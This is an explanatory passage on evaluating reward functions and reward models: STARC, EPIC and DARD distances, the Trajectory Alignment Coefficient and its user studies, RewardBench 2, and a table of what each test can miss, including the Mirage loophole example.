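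To compare two reward functions, one version of STARC replaces each reward with the action's advantage under a fixed policy, such as acting at random. Shaping doesn't change advantages, and an advantage already averages over the possible next states, so this removes both kinds of harmless difference. The method then divides each set of advantages by its overall size and measures the distance between the two results.

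The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The guarantee for other distances, d, concerns a learner that changes its policy without lowering its return under the learned reward. Its loss under the true reward is at most

U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × d

where U is a constant for the environment and the two returns in brackets are under the true reward. If U were 2, for example, a distance of 0.05 would limit the loss to a tenth of the whole range. This covers any such change of policy, so it still holds if training stops early.

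Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the worst-case loss. If the distance is large, at least one change that the learned reward permits does damage in proportion to the distance. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small. They show that EPIC guarantees neither the upper nor the lower limit in this form.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. The theory covers only finite worlds. When Skalse and colleagues estimated distances for a robot arm with continuous movements, they got 0.90 for a reward function that differed from the true one only by shaping, although the correct distance was 0. They got 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The estimates ranked the test functions correctly, but 0.90 was too far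 from the correct value to use in the formula above.

A more basic problem is that all three distances compare a reward function with the true one, and an engineer who had the true one would train on it. The distances are therefore most useful for testing a learning method on tasks where the true reward function is known, before using it on a task where it isn't. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing reward models learned by different methods for the same task. If several agree closely, they are more likely to be right, though they could share a mistake.

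### Agreement with a person's ranking

Without a true reward function, an engineer can compare a proposed one with somebody's judgement of whole behaviours. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. (A trajectory is one complete run of behaviour.) A person ranks some trajectories, the reward function ranks them by return, and the coefficient is

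(P − Q) ÷ √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and Y₀ the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula, known as Kendall's tau-b, ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Suppose a safe drive earns 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. These rewards put the three outcomes in the right order. But a drive with a 90% chance of arriving safely and a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The reward function orders five of the six pairs among these four options as most people would, and one the other way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

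The coefficient counts every disagreement equally. A reward function whose only error was ranking the parked car above the safe drive would also score 0.67, though it would produce a useless car rather than a dangerous one. An engineer has to look at which pairs disagree as well as how many.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by asking 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All of them could see a ranking of 12 trajectories and watch the clips. They chose the function that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they found the work easier when they had it. The ranking supposedly came from an expert, but the researchers had generated it from the task's true score. A real expert would make mistakes and would need time to produce the ranking, and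 the study didn't count that time.

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real design work. In it, 11 practitioners set the eight weights in the reward function for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. This time one of the researchers had judged 148 pairs of clips by eye. All the practitioners could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

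Policies trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference is large, but so are the standard errors, at 18 and 20 percentage points. The coefficient didn't save much labour. People with it adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient. On three standard tasks, these models did at least as well as those trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. An engineer who trains a model this way needs new comparisons to test it, because a high coefficient on the training pairs is then only weak evidence that the model matches people's preferences.

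### Benchmarks for reward models

Developers of language models test their reward models in a similar way, on large shared collections of ranked answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, mostly gives a reward model four answers to a question and checks whether the best one gets the highest score, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The questions test factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, following precise instructions and staying on topic. Another part has questions with several equally good answers, which should all get similar scores, above those of the wrong answers. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench.

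The scores predicted fairly well how well a reward model would pick the best of several finished answers. They predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably. A reward model with a high score could still produce a poor policy, particularly if the reward model and the policy had started from different base models. Picking among finished answers only requires accurate scoring of text that the language model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes.

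Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy tends to write. A less accurate model that spreads those scores further apart can do better. Since different policies write different answers, the best reward model for one may be a poor choice for another, which a single ranking of reward models can't show.

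### What each test needs and what it can miss

| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training a policy and watching it | A simulator and an algorithm that can learn the task | Flaws that appear only with a stronger learner or in a changed environment |
| Ranking a few outcomes by hand | Outcomes that people agree about | Loopholes that nobody thought of |
| EPIC | The true reward function and a sample of moves | Flaws outside the sample; it can also reject a good learned reward |
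| DARD | The same, plus a model of the possible moves | Flaws that appear only if the possible moves change |
| STARC | The true reward function and access to the environment | Flaws that appear only in another environment |
| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | A person's ranking of sampled behaviour | How serious a disagreement is, and behaviour outside the sample |
| Reward-model benchmark | Questions with ranked answers | Answers that a policy starts to write only during training |

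The choice of sample can decide the result. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true reward in their maze except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. On moves sampled from an expert, who never went near that spot, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward was almost zero. On random moves it was 0.02, smaller than for any of the learned reward functions. Yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward function.

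Mixing the expert's moves with random ones raised the distance to 0.40, because the expert's moves led round the wall and the random ones then strayed towards the spot. In a larger task, an engineer may not know which mixture would reach the equivalent place, and a learner that is good at finding reward may get there first. It therefore makes sense to add the learner's behaviour to the sample as training goes on and repeat the comparison.
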